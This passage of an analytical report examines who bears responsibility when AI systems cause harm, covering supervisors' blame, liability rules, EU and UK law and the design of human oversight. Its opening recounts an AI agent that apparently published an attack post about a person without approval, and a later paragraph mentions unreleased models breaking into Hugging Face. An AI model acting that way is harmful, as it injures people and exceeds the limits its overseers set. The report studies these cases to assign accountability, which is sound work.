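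The operator later came forward, still anonymously, with an explanation that Shambaugh includes in his account, the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator called the project a kind of social experiment, denied ordering the attack and said they had not read the post before it appeared. When the agent reported comments on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down", although the operator did not know when it was added. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

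Shambaugh cannot verify this account. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Under all three explanations, a person could have prevented the harm. Even if the agent acted alone, the operator chose to launch it, gave it a public blog and told it not to ask before responding. The operator could have required approval for each post or decided not to run the agent.

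The AI companies had less opportunity to intervene. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator was at the end of this chain but was not a moral crumple zone, because they had more control over the agent's conduct than anyone else and avoided most of the consequences by staying anonymous.

Someone was therefore to blame for the incident, but nobody could identify them. A rule requiring operators to register their agents would have made it possible to do so.

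Nguyen and colleagues could accept much of this. They say that accountability is impossible only while an arrangement stays as it is, and that changing the rules or incentives could resolve most of their conditions. The hopeless cases are attempts to hold the AI itself to account, because it cannot experience punishment or remorse. For these they suggest making humans liable regardless of fault, or restricting deployment.

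If an organisation can foresee that nobody will be able to answer for a system's mistakes, it is responsible for deciding to use the system anyway. Baum and colleagues treat that decision as part of the duty of oversight. This reply has limits, since an organisation may not foresee the problem, and people can run agents without any organisation behind them. But the council cannot create a job that nobody can do and then claim that accountability was impossible, because it could have declined to buy the system, a decision the caseworker could not make for it.

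### Two versions of the caseworker's case

Suppose the caseworker approves the flag on the newly married claimant from the earlier example, and the claimant loses her benefit. Whether the caseworker deserves blame depends on the other facts of the case.

| | Facts that excuse | Facts that do not excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 400 flags in six hours | 30 flags in six hours |
| Information | A score with no reasons | The score, the tax record and the marriage certificate on one screen |
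| Training | Nothing about surname changes | A session on surname changes, which the caseworker skipped without a good reason |
| Authority | The manager forbids leaving flags undecided | The caseworker can reject a flag or ask for more time |
| Conduct | Reads 30 files, approves the rest as instructed and complains in writing about the workload | Approves all 30 flags unread and goes home early |

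If the caseworker could not have read every file and did not know that this flag was wrong, disciplining them for the approval would be unfair. They would still owe the claimant an honest account of what happened, and the council would owe her both an account and her money. If the caseworker never mentioned the impossible workload, even though complaining was safe and might have helped, they might deserve some criticism for that, but they still would not deserve blame for each wrong approval.

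On the other set of facts, the caseworker had the time, information and authority to prevent the error. Not knowing that surname mismatches are often innocent is a poor excuse for someone who skipped the training session that explained it. Zimmerman would still ask whether the caseworker knew that skipping it was wrong. But an employer can reasonably expect staff to attend training and read the files they approve, so discipline would be fair. The vendor might also be at fault for treating a new surname as a sign of fraud, and the council should still repay the claimant instead of leaving her to seek the money from the caseworker.

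Many real cases will fall between these two. A caseworker with 60 flags a day has six minutes for each, which may be enough to notice a marriage certificate but not to discover that a tax record is out of date. It could be fair to blame that caseworker for missing the certificate but not for missing the outdated record.

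## Can the law move responsibility to those able to act?

Legislators and courts can move responsibility up an AI supply chain, and they have started to do so for physical injuries, credit scores and self-driving cars. These changes do much less for claimants who lose a benefit because they were wrongly flagged for fraud.

Economists usually start from the "cheapest cost avoider" principle, which the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in the 1960s. Under this principle, the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Because the aim is to prevent future accidents, that party may not be the one who most deserves blame for what happened.

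### Fifty deployers and one fix

Suppose a developer supplies the same system to 50 deployers. Errors cost each deployer an average of €20,000 a year, or €1 million in total. The developer could prevent 80% of these losses, or €800,000, by spending €200,000 a year on a fix. Extra review would cost each deployer €15,000 a year and prevent only €8,000 of losses. The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, because it would spend €0.25 to prevent each euro of loss, while a deployer would spend almost €1.90.

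The table shows the result of different liability rules if everyone spends money only when it saves them more than it costs.

| Who must pay for the losses | Does the developer make the fix? | Do deployers add review? | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so the victims bear them | No | No | €1,000,000 |
| The deployers | No | No | €1,000,000 |
| The deployers' supervisors | No | No | €1,000,000 |
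| The developer | Yes | No | €400,000 |
| The developer and the deployers, half each | Yes | No | €400,000 |
| Anyone who was careless | Yes | No | €400,000 |

The €400,000 is the cost of the fix plus the €200,000 of losses it does not prevent. Making the deployers liable compensates the victims but prevents no errors. Making the supervisors liable may not even compensate the victims, since few employees could pay. Supervisors also cannot buy the fix or the extra review.

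The fix is worth making once the developer's share of the loss exceeds 25%, because it then saves the developer more than €200,000. The 33% share that a Florida jury assigned to Tesla would be enough.

A rule based on carelessness also works here, at least in principle. The American judge Learned Hand set out a formula in 1947 under which a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Under that test, the developer must make the fix, but the deployers may skip the extra review. To apply the test, however, a court would need to know what the fix costs and how well it works, and the developer has that information.

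### Why the parties may not strike a bargain

If bargaining were free, the choice between these rules might not matter, as the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960. If the deployers were liable, each could offer the developer €5,000 a year for the fix, which would save that deployer €16,000. The developer would receive €250,000 for work that costs €200,000, and everyone would gain.

In practice, 50 organisations that may not know of one another would have to agree. No single deployer would pay €200,000 to save €16,000, so at least 13 would have to join. Each would also be tempted to let the others pay, because the developer runs one model for everybody and a fix would reach those who had not contributed. The developer could prevent this by selling the fix as an optional extra, but it would then have to admit that the standard version is less safe. Customers who cannot see the test results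 would not know what the extra was worth, and many have signed standard terms that leave little room to negotiate.

The victims also take no part in the negotiation. If a council bears only a small part of the loss from a wrong decision and the claimant bears the rest, the council will not pay much to prevent the error. In this example, if the deployers bear less than a quarter of the losses, the fix costs them more than it saves, even if all 50 share the bill.

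Catalini and colleagues find the same problem with checking AI outputs. Each deployer pays the full cost of its own checks, but other organisations benefit from the resulting tools and safety knowledge. The incentive to check is weakest when enforcement is lax or the harm is spread thinly and appears late.

### When the deployer should bear the cost

The answer changes if the losses come from misuse. Suppose the 50 organisations use the system for decisions that its instructions rule out. Each could prevent 80% of its losses by spending €1,000 a year on training and access controls. The developer could achieve the same only by monitoring how every customer uses the system, which would cost €2 million a year.

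If the deployers are liable, they spend €50,000 between them, losses fall to €200,000, and the total cost is €250,000. If the developer is liable for everything, it will not spend €2 million to prevent €800,000 in losses, and the deployers have no reason to spend anything. Losses stay at €1 million, and the developer will probably raise its prices, so careful customers help pay for the losses that careless ones cause.

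This example supports a common objection to upstream liability, that it can make parties downstream less careful. Though a good objection to making the developer liable for the whole loss, it is a poor one to making the developer liable for part of it, since deployers would still pay for some of their own carelessness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economic analysis of accident law, warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in prevention.

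Some proposals give up downstream liability in exchange for simplicity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited and exclusive developer liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. "Exclusive" means that victims could claim only from the developer. This makes the most sense when a deployer could do little to prevent the disaster, and the least when an organisation removed a safeguard.

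### Software becomes a product

The EU is about to make software companies liable for many injuries without proof of fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), the new Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads brain scans. The system misses a bleed, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient suffers lasting damage. The patient can claim from the manufacturer, which here means the company that developed the system or put its name on it. If the underlying model was the defective component, the patient can also claim from the company that made it. Each liable company may have to pay the full amount, and the companies can then settle their shares between themselves.

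The patient must still show that the system was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed bleed does not prove this, because no diagnostic tool finds every bleed. But the directive lowers two of the barriers that secrecy creates:

- If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
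- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

A court will also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a patient might use this rule against the provider of a system that radiologists could not properly oversee.

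Article 13 of the directive matters most for the radiologist. Under it, a third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The manufacturer therefore cannot pay the patient less on the grounds that a radiologist should have caught the error. It may still be able to recover part of the money from the hospital or the radiologist under national law, so the rule protects the patient more reliably than it protects the radiologist.

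Contract terms cannot limit what a company owes an injured person under the directive, so suppliers' disclaimers to their customers would not bind this patient.

### Can developers, small firms and foreign suppliers carry this liability?

The directive partly accepts the objection that a developer cannot foresee every defect in a system that behaves unpredictably. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, although Member States may remove this defence in some cases. A company therefore cannot rely on its own failure to run a known test. The defence also takes account of knowledge throughout the period in which the product remained under the manufacturer's control, so a company that keeps updating a hosted model cannot rely only on what was known on the day of sale.

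The model company has another defence if the defect comes from the design of the vendor's product. For example, it would not have to pay if the defect was an alarm threshold that the vendor had set badly.

The burden could be heavy for small firms, because a vendor with five employees is liable to an injured patient on the same terms as a large company. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who builds his own software, says in *Neue Produkthaftung* that he thinks the new rules matter more to small software makers than the AI Act does. The directive's one concession to small suppliers of software components is that a larger manufacturer that builds the component into its product can agree by contract not to recover its losses from them.

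Liability also does little to motivate a company that cannot pay. A vendor with €150,000 in assets can lose only €150,000, so a possible €1 million claim gives it no financial reason to spend €200,000 on a fix. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged less for safer systems. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that some small companies selling to customers lack the power or access to reduce every risk. Charging them more would not change that. Joint liability with the company that supplied a defective model therefore makes more sense for both vendor and victim.

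If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, they can claim from a company that provides warehousing, packaging or dispatch. These rules work better for physical goods, such as kettles, than for a model on an American server, which nobody warehouses or dispatches. It is much easier to claim from a European vendor that sells the finished product under its own name, though the vendor may then have to seek compensation from the foreign supplier itself.

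The directive also depends on national laws, which Member States must have in place by 9 December. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, Januschewsky reported on 4 December. People generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country has adopted it, so some injured people may have to wait for the stronger rights.

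### Losses that product liability does not cover

The claimant in the council example would probably get nothing from the new directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but a wrongly stopped benefit is a financial loss. If the stress made her ill, she might have a claim for the illness, but she would have to persuade a court that a fraud score can lack "safety" in the required sense.

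The gap also matters for AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The article contrasts this with JPMorgan's terms, which make the client bear an agent's losses.

A separate proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, could have helped with some of these losses by making existing fault-based claims easier to prove. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* timeline, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. It would not have created a right to compensation where national law gave none.

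In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the idea. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the 2026 changes to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Her reply addresses safety duties better than compensation, because fines under the Act go to public authorities, not to the people harmed.

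Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants new rules to cover testing and development as well. The Product Liability Directive does not already do this, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive may therefore not cover OpenAI's unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face.

Two US Senate bills would shift liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. Deployers would be liable in narrower circumstances, such as after substantially modifying a system. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would shield developers from many claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided the developers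 publish information about how the systems work and fail.

The RISE Act would give professionals more knowledge but also leave them as the main target for claims. Whether that is fair depends on whether the published information lets a doctor recognise a wrong output in the time available. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January. Lawmakers proposed further AI safeguards during the summer and early autumn, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*.

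### Looking for fault along the whole chain

Where no special rule applies, victims usually have to prove that someone was careless. In *Locating fault for AI harms*, Fraser and Suzor (2025) propose a way to establish fault without having to identify a single culprit. They draw on system safety, a field of engineering that explains accidents by failures of control across a whole system, including its organisations, rather than by one broken part or careless operator. They apply this approach to three legal questions about each party in the chain: what it could foresee, what care was reasonable, and how far it was responsible for causing the harm.

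In the earlier case of the newly married claimant whose surname did not match her tax record, the vendor could foresee that people change their names, and reasonable care would have included testing the mismatch rule on past claims. The council could foresee that one caseworker could not check 400 flags. The caseworker could foresee that some unread flags were wrong, but reasonable care in six hours might amount to reading 30 files and reporting the problem. The model company may not have been careless if its model read the names correctly.

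On this analysis, the caseworker's error does not cancel the vendor's, and the parties are not equally responsible merely because they all contributed. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, likewise argue that many parties have some control over a complex technology, though none has complete control, and that shared duties could turn gaps in liability into overlaps. An overlap helps the victim by providing several parties to claim from, but it can also make a lawsuit longer and more expensive.

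Liability depends heavily on how precisely a party must have foreseen the harm. Abungu (2026) expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and developers to describe the particular chain of events, which will often look bizarre. In the council example, a claimant would say that a fraud system can obviously flag honest people, while the vendor would say that nobody could have predicted this combination of a letter, a tax record and a new surname.

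Abungu argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that excusing developers because the harm came about in a new or obscure way puts responsibility in the wrong place. Blycha and colleagues make a similar point, noting that the law in several countries requires a party to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. They add that published reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions have made such harm foreseeable to deployers too.

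This answers only part of the developers' objection. The maker of a general-purpose model can foresee that some customers will misuse it, but may have no reasonable way to prevent a particular misuse. A party that foresees a harm is negligent only if it also fails to take reasonable care. Strict liability would remove that requirement, but Blycha and colleagues warn that imposing it on those who deploy agents could deter the use of agents if organisations cannot manage or insure the risk.

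Fault rules can also discourage research into risks. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) observes that the parties best able to foresee harmful AI behaviour, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. Courts can counter this by asking what a reasonable developer would have tested.

Mozilla (2025) proposes fault-based liability as the baseline for every company in the chain, with stricter liability reserved for certain cases. It would also ease or shift the burden of proof and improve access to evidence. These changes would help claimants more directly than a new theory of fault, since a claimant cannot prove what the vendor failed to test without seeing the vendor's records.

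English law already lets a court look beyond the person who made the last decision. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that publishes non-binding statements of the law, consulted in 2026 on a draft statement about harm from AI. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, a court should ask whether the organisation took reasonable steps to choose a model and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. The council's managers made both choices before the caseworker saw any flags.

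The taskforce also considers hospitals, which have a duty to their patients that they cannot delegate. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that a National Health Service trust could be liable for a fault in a third party's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. This gives the patient an easily identifiable defendant and leaves the trust with the harder job of finding out what went wrong upstream. A large trust is more likely than a patient to succeed at that, though its chances may still not be good.

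### When the score counts as the decision

Courts can also move a duty by deciding that the important decision happened earlier. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, a lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

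The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court reasoned that people would lose protection if only the bank's final act counted as the decision. The bank could not explain the score because it generally did not have the information, and the credit agency that did have it would then owe no explanation under the rules on automated decisions.

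EU data protection law allows solely automated decisions with serious effects only in limited circumstances, and usually gives the person a right to human intervention and to contest the result. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the legal duty falls on the credit agency and not just on the lender. The CJEU's judgment moves the duty to an organisation that can explain and change the score.

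The same reasoning could apply to the council's system, but SCHUFA scored people for its own business and decided how to use their data. If the vendor processes claims only on the council's instructions, data protection law will probably treat the council as the responsible party. The duty would then move from the caseworker to the council, but not to the vendor.

The judgment could also place a duty on a company that lacks some of the knowledge it needs. Whether a score counts as a decision depends on how heavily customers rely on it, which an agency cannot observe directly. But the agency can ask customers for their refusal rates or require them by contract to consider other evidence.

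Data protection regulators have also refused to let organisations blame their software. Reed and colleagues recount that the Dutch tax authority defended its benefit scoring partly by arguing that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch regulator rejected this because the authority was responsible for choosing to use the system and act on its output.

### A person in the driving seat who is not the driver

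The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the supervisor more than any rule discussed so far. It creates a legal role called the "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they can control a self-driving car but is not driving it. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, this person cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. The "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible if the car speeds or runs a red light, and must meet continuing safety requirements. The regulator can fine this entity or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

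The user-in-charge keeps the duties that a person in the car can carry out, such as having insurance and being fit to drive. They must also take over if the car signals them to. The signal must give them enough time, and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond. These requirements guard against the unfair handovers that Elish described for autopilots. But a user who fails to take over in time loses the protection, so courts may still have to decide whether the user had enough time.

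Victims can receive compensation before anyone resolves that question. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was liable, including the manufacturer.

The protection depends on the car being approved. Reed and colleagues quote the Act's requirement that its safety principles aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". They suggest that AI in other regulated work should similarly perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. A fraud system that is wrong in 77% of its flags would be unlikely to meet that standard if an experienced investigator did better.

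The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber crash, because she was monitoring a prototype that nobody had approved to drive itself. Drivers who use driver-assistance systems also remain responsible. In 2025 the British government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. No user-in-charge can rely on the immunity until the authorities approve a car under the Act.

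Legislators could give other supervisors similar protection, but they would first have to find someone willing and able to take on the duties. A carmaker can test how its vehicle brakes on most kinds of road, whereas the fraud vendor cannot promise that every council's records are accurate. A comparable law would therefore have to leave the council responsible for its data.

### Reaching suppliers through their customers

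Reed and colleagues propose three ways for regulators to reach AI suppliers.

Regulators can require the firms they regulate to obtain certain contract terms from suppliers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already does this for outsourcing. A bank must ensure that its supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the bank, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms.

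This approach helps with the bargaining problem in the example of 50 deployers. A vendor can refuse a single council that asks for error rates, but it will lose the whole market if it refuses terms that every council must obtain. Reed and colleagues say that even non-binding guidance on what to ask for would make refusal harder. They expect suppliers to resist firm promises about agents, whose unwanted actions are hard to predict. A vendor can still promise to report a known fault or an update, because doing so doesn't require predicting what an agent will do.

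A government can also regulate important suppliers directly. Under the UK's critical third parties regime, which began in 2025, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruption, and take part in incident management exercises. Reed and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that major AI providers were expected to be designated by the end of the year.

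These rules suit the dependence on a few model companies, but they protect the financial system, not individual customers. An AI model that treated thousands of loan applicants unfairly might never threaten financial stability. Councils have no equivalent regime, and their vendor would be too small to fall under this one.

Regulating foreign suppliers is politically as well as legally difficult, because their home governments may object. British regulators plan to cooperate with regulators in a supplier's home country, which works only if that country has similar rules. Reed and colleagues also warn that if every country extends its own rules to the same few companies, the requirements will overlap and conflict. Regulators may lack the expertise to interpret what suppliers tell them, so the law might have to require the large AI providers to do some of the analysis.

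Finally, they want regulation to require far more exchange of information along the chain. Some risks are known only to suppliers, and regulators cannot write rules for a risk they have never heard of. Once the customer has the information, it may have to design its own safeguards. This gives the council a more demanding job, but one it could do, provided the vendor must answer its questions and someone on its staff understands the answers.

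### Named managers inside the deployer

Responsibility can also move upwards within the organisation that uses the system. The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis showed how easily top bankers could avoid personal responsibility for failures. It now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but it must show that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position.

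A case about ordinary software shows how the law could place responsibility for AI on people able to act. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly managed its main supplier. It was his job to find out whether the supplier was ready, even though he had not written its software or run its servers.

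For AI, the regime is partly untested. Reed and colleagues infer from the FCA's published approach that the regulator is unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence when a firm fails to achieve the required outcomes. However, the Mills Review, a 2026 review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, left the issue to future reform of liability rules. It acknowledged that delegating functions to agents could make it hard to identify a responsible person.

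If a similar rule applied to the council, a named director would have to approve the decision to give one caseworker 400 flags a day. The director controls staffing and can negotiate with the vendor or suspend the system. Being personally accountable for the decision would give the director a reason to read the caseworker's complaint about workload.

But a director can also become a convenient person to blame. If the vendor hides a fault that no reasonable questions would have uncovered, punishing the director would again hold someone responsible for what they could not reasonably have prevented. The "reasonable steps" test guards against this better than automatic liability would. However, managers may collect paperwork to prove they took reasonable steps, whether or not it improves the system.

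The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a related idea for developers. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, companies that follow the code's rules on systemic risk must define who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking those risks. They must also give these people suitable staff, money, computing power and access to information. Legislators could attach the same condition to any named role in a deployer, so that a council could not make a director or caseworker responsible for the fraud system without giving them the means to do the job.

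## Can the supervisor's job be made possible to do?

An organisation can often make a supervisor's job possible, but only by changing the workload, the software and the consequences of speaking up, none of which the supervisor controls. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) traces the problem to how the AI Act divides the work of oversight. The vendor identifies the oversight measures without knowing how the council works, and the caseworker, the weakest link in the chain, has to apply them. The duties may then not match what each party can do, "with a consequent misplacement of accountability".

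The main proposed remedy is for the vendor and the council to design the oversight together before the council first uses the system, although the Act does not expressly require this. The council would define and test the caseworker's tasks and decide how long they should take. The vendor would supply a screen that the council can adjust. For example, the council may want staff to judge a claim before they see its score, which they cannot do if the screen always opens with the score.

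### Better conditions for the reviewer

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives a longer list of changes. The EDPS monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Most of the paper's measures would suit a council, although it does not bind one and offers no legal interpretation.

The EDPS wants deployers to give supervisors decent working conditions, enough time for each review and the freedom to override the system without fear of the consequences. Training should include real examples of the system's failures and explain which kind of mistake does more harm. When something goes wrong, the organisation should look for causes in its procedures, alarms and software instead of blaming whoever was on duty.

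Providers should supply a clear interface, an explanation of each output and a confidence score. The system should also detect cases it cannot handle and pass them to a person in time. A benefits system built this way would present a claim with conflicting income records as unresolved rather than as suspected fraud.

The evidence for these measures is mixed. The EDPS cites research showing that people who see an automated aid fail during training can become less prone to automation bias. Explanations are less certain to help. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. A message such as "surname does not match tax record" might likewise make a bad flag look well founded.

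The freedom to override may also achieve little if the employer's goals stay the same. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests above fairness. Staff at a council that permits overrides but keeps its savings target might likewise put the target above fairness.

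One of the EDPS's most concrete tools is Threat Image Projection, which is used in airport security. It inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they spotted them. This keeps people alert for a rare event and measures how often they notice it. If the council planted honest claims in the caseworker's queue, they would work the same way.

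The EDPS also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. That person can check the first reviewer's decision, or both can judge the case independently. At €6 a review, the council would pay €12 per flag. A cheaper option is to check a sample, but the EDPS warns that this usually finds harm only after it has happened and leaves people outside the sample unprotected. A caseworker who reads 30 of 400 flags is in effect checking a sample, and the other 370 claimants are outside it.

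The work also has to be bearable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops about overseeing an AI system that has taken over a task the participants used to do. It relates the participants' needs to a theory that good work is stimulating, lets people master skills and act autonomously, connects them with others, and is tolerable. The council could let the caseworker investigate a few claims a week from start to finish, which would make the job more interesting and help preserve the skill that supervision requires.

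### Planning for supervisors who fail

Training and better screens help most if supervisors are able and willing to do the job. The legal scholar Johann Laux assumes that they may not be, and proposes "institutionalised distrust", which the EDPS summarises. Democracies hold elections and let courts overrule ministers because officials may be mistaken or self-interested, and these checks give citizens better grounds for trust. Laux derives six principles for human oversight from this idea.

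| Principle | How the council could apply it |
|---|---|
| Justification | Publish a report on why it needs the system and what it expects to gain |
| Periodic mandates | Change its outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide the doubtful cases |
| Limited institutional competence | Let the auditors inspect the fraud programme but not run it |
| Legal accountability | Make sure claimants can challenge a decision in court |
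| Transparency | Publish how caseworkers performed in tests, and whether they used AI to check the AI |

A manager could misuse this idea to justify closer surveillance of the caseworker. But most of the measures in the table restrict the council, which has more power to cause or prevent errors than the caseworker does. Some of the measures also conflict. For example, a new auditor is less likely to have grown close to the council's managers, but will know less about the system.

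Laux accepts that distrust cannot make AI risk-free. The EDPS adds that his approach may fail where an organisation's unwritten norms are biased. For example, having three people decide a case will not help much if all three believe their job is to save money.

### Evidence before adoption

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green found that people could not do what oversight policies asked of them. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must write a report justifying the algorithm and the planned oversight. The public or an elected body would then decide whether to approve it.

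The report must first show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police use of facial recognition. For the rest, he asks how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. An algorithm that has passed rigorous tests could make most decisions that follow fixed rules. An untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion. In cases between these two, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

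Benefit fraud involves both kinds of decision. Checking whether an income exceeds a limit is close to applying a rule, but deciding whether a claimant meant to deceive the council requires judgement. Green's approach might therefore allow software to compare incomes while leaving accusations of fraud to people.

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can oversee it. Developers would first run quick experiments with members of the public to find common mistakes and try out remedies, then test the people who will do the job. The agency would need a plan for monitoring their oversight after adoption, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race.

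Green's example for the approval stage is Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2018, city departments there have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval.

The process would also change who takes the blame. Green argues that leaders who adopt a flawed system without evidence that staff can oversee it should not be allowed to "foist blame on staff". He would still hold staff accountable for what they could reasonably do. To illustrate current practice, he cites the case of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so the first question should have been why the police were using it.

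Green's process would be slow and expensive for a small council. Several councils could share the cost of the early experiments, but each would still have to check its own staffing and records. Delay also does harm if the system would have been better than current practice. And public approval could make a harmful system seem respectable, much as Green fears that effective human oversight could make an unjust algorithm harder to oppose.

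### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the supervisor has learned about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives a detailed example for hiring software, including questions about how often anyone monitors the system, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether supervisors can adjust a ranking.

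An auditor can answer such questions with little effort. A "no" shows that the supervisor lacks something the job requires, such as a stop button, but a "yes" is much weaker evidence that the supervisor can do the job. The council could provide training, authority and a stop button and still give the caseworker only 54 seconds per flag.

Finding out whether supervisors catch errors requires observing them at the task. Langer and colleagues describe experiments in which supervisors would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs and corrected them accurately. Researchers could also compare different screens or working conditions. Such studies require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the studies, since a software update or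 a change of staff could alter the results.

The council could run a small version of this test by giving its reviewers 200 old flags, half of them known to be wrong. At 12 minutes each, the reviews would take 40 hours and cost €1,200 in wages. If the reviewers caught 80 of the 100 errors, their true detection rate would probably be between about 71% and 87%. But reviewers will become suspicious if half the files contain errors. If only 5% did, as in ordinary work, the council would need 2,000 files to include 100 errors, and the wages would come to €12,000. The reviewers would also have to work at their usual pace, or the test would be a poor measure of how they perform in ordinary work.

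The test should also count the correct flags that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every wrong flag.

Neither method settles what counts as good enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* notes that there is no objectively correct answer to how safe is "safe enough". Fairness is harder still, because it has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without clear standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. The council can reduce this risk by setting its pass mark before it sees the results.

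### Protections for the person in the role

A supervisor who finds a problem also needs to be able to act on it safely. Several protections have precedents in aviation and medicine, though mostly in jobs that do not involve overseeing AI.

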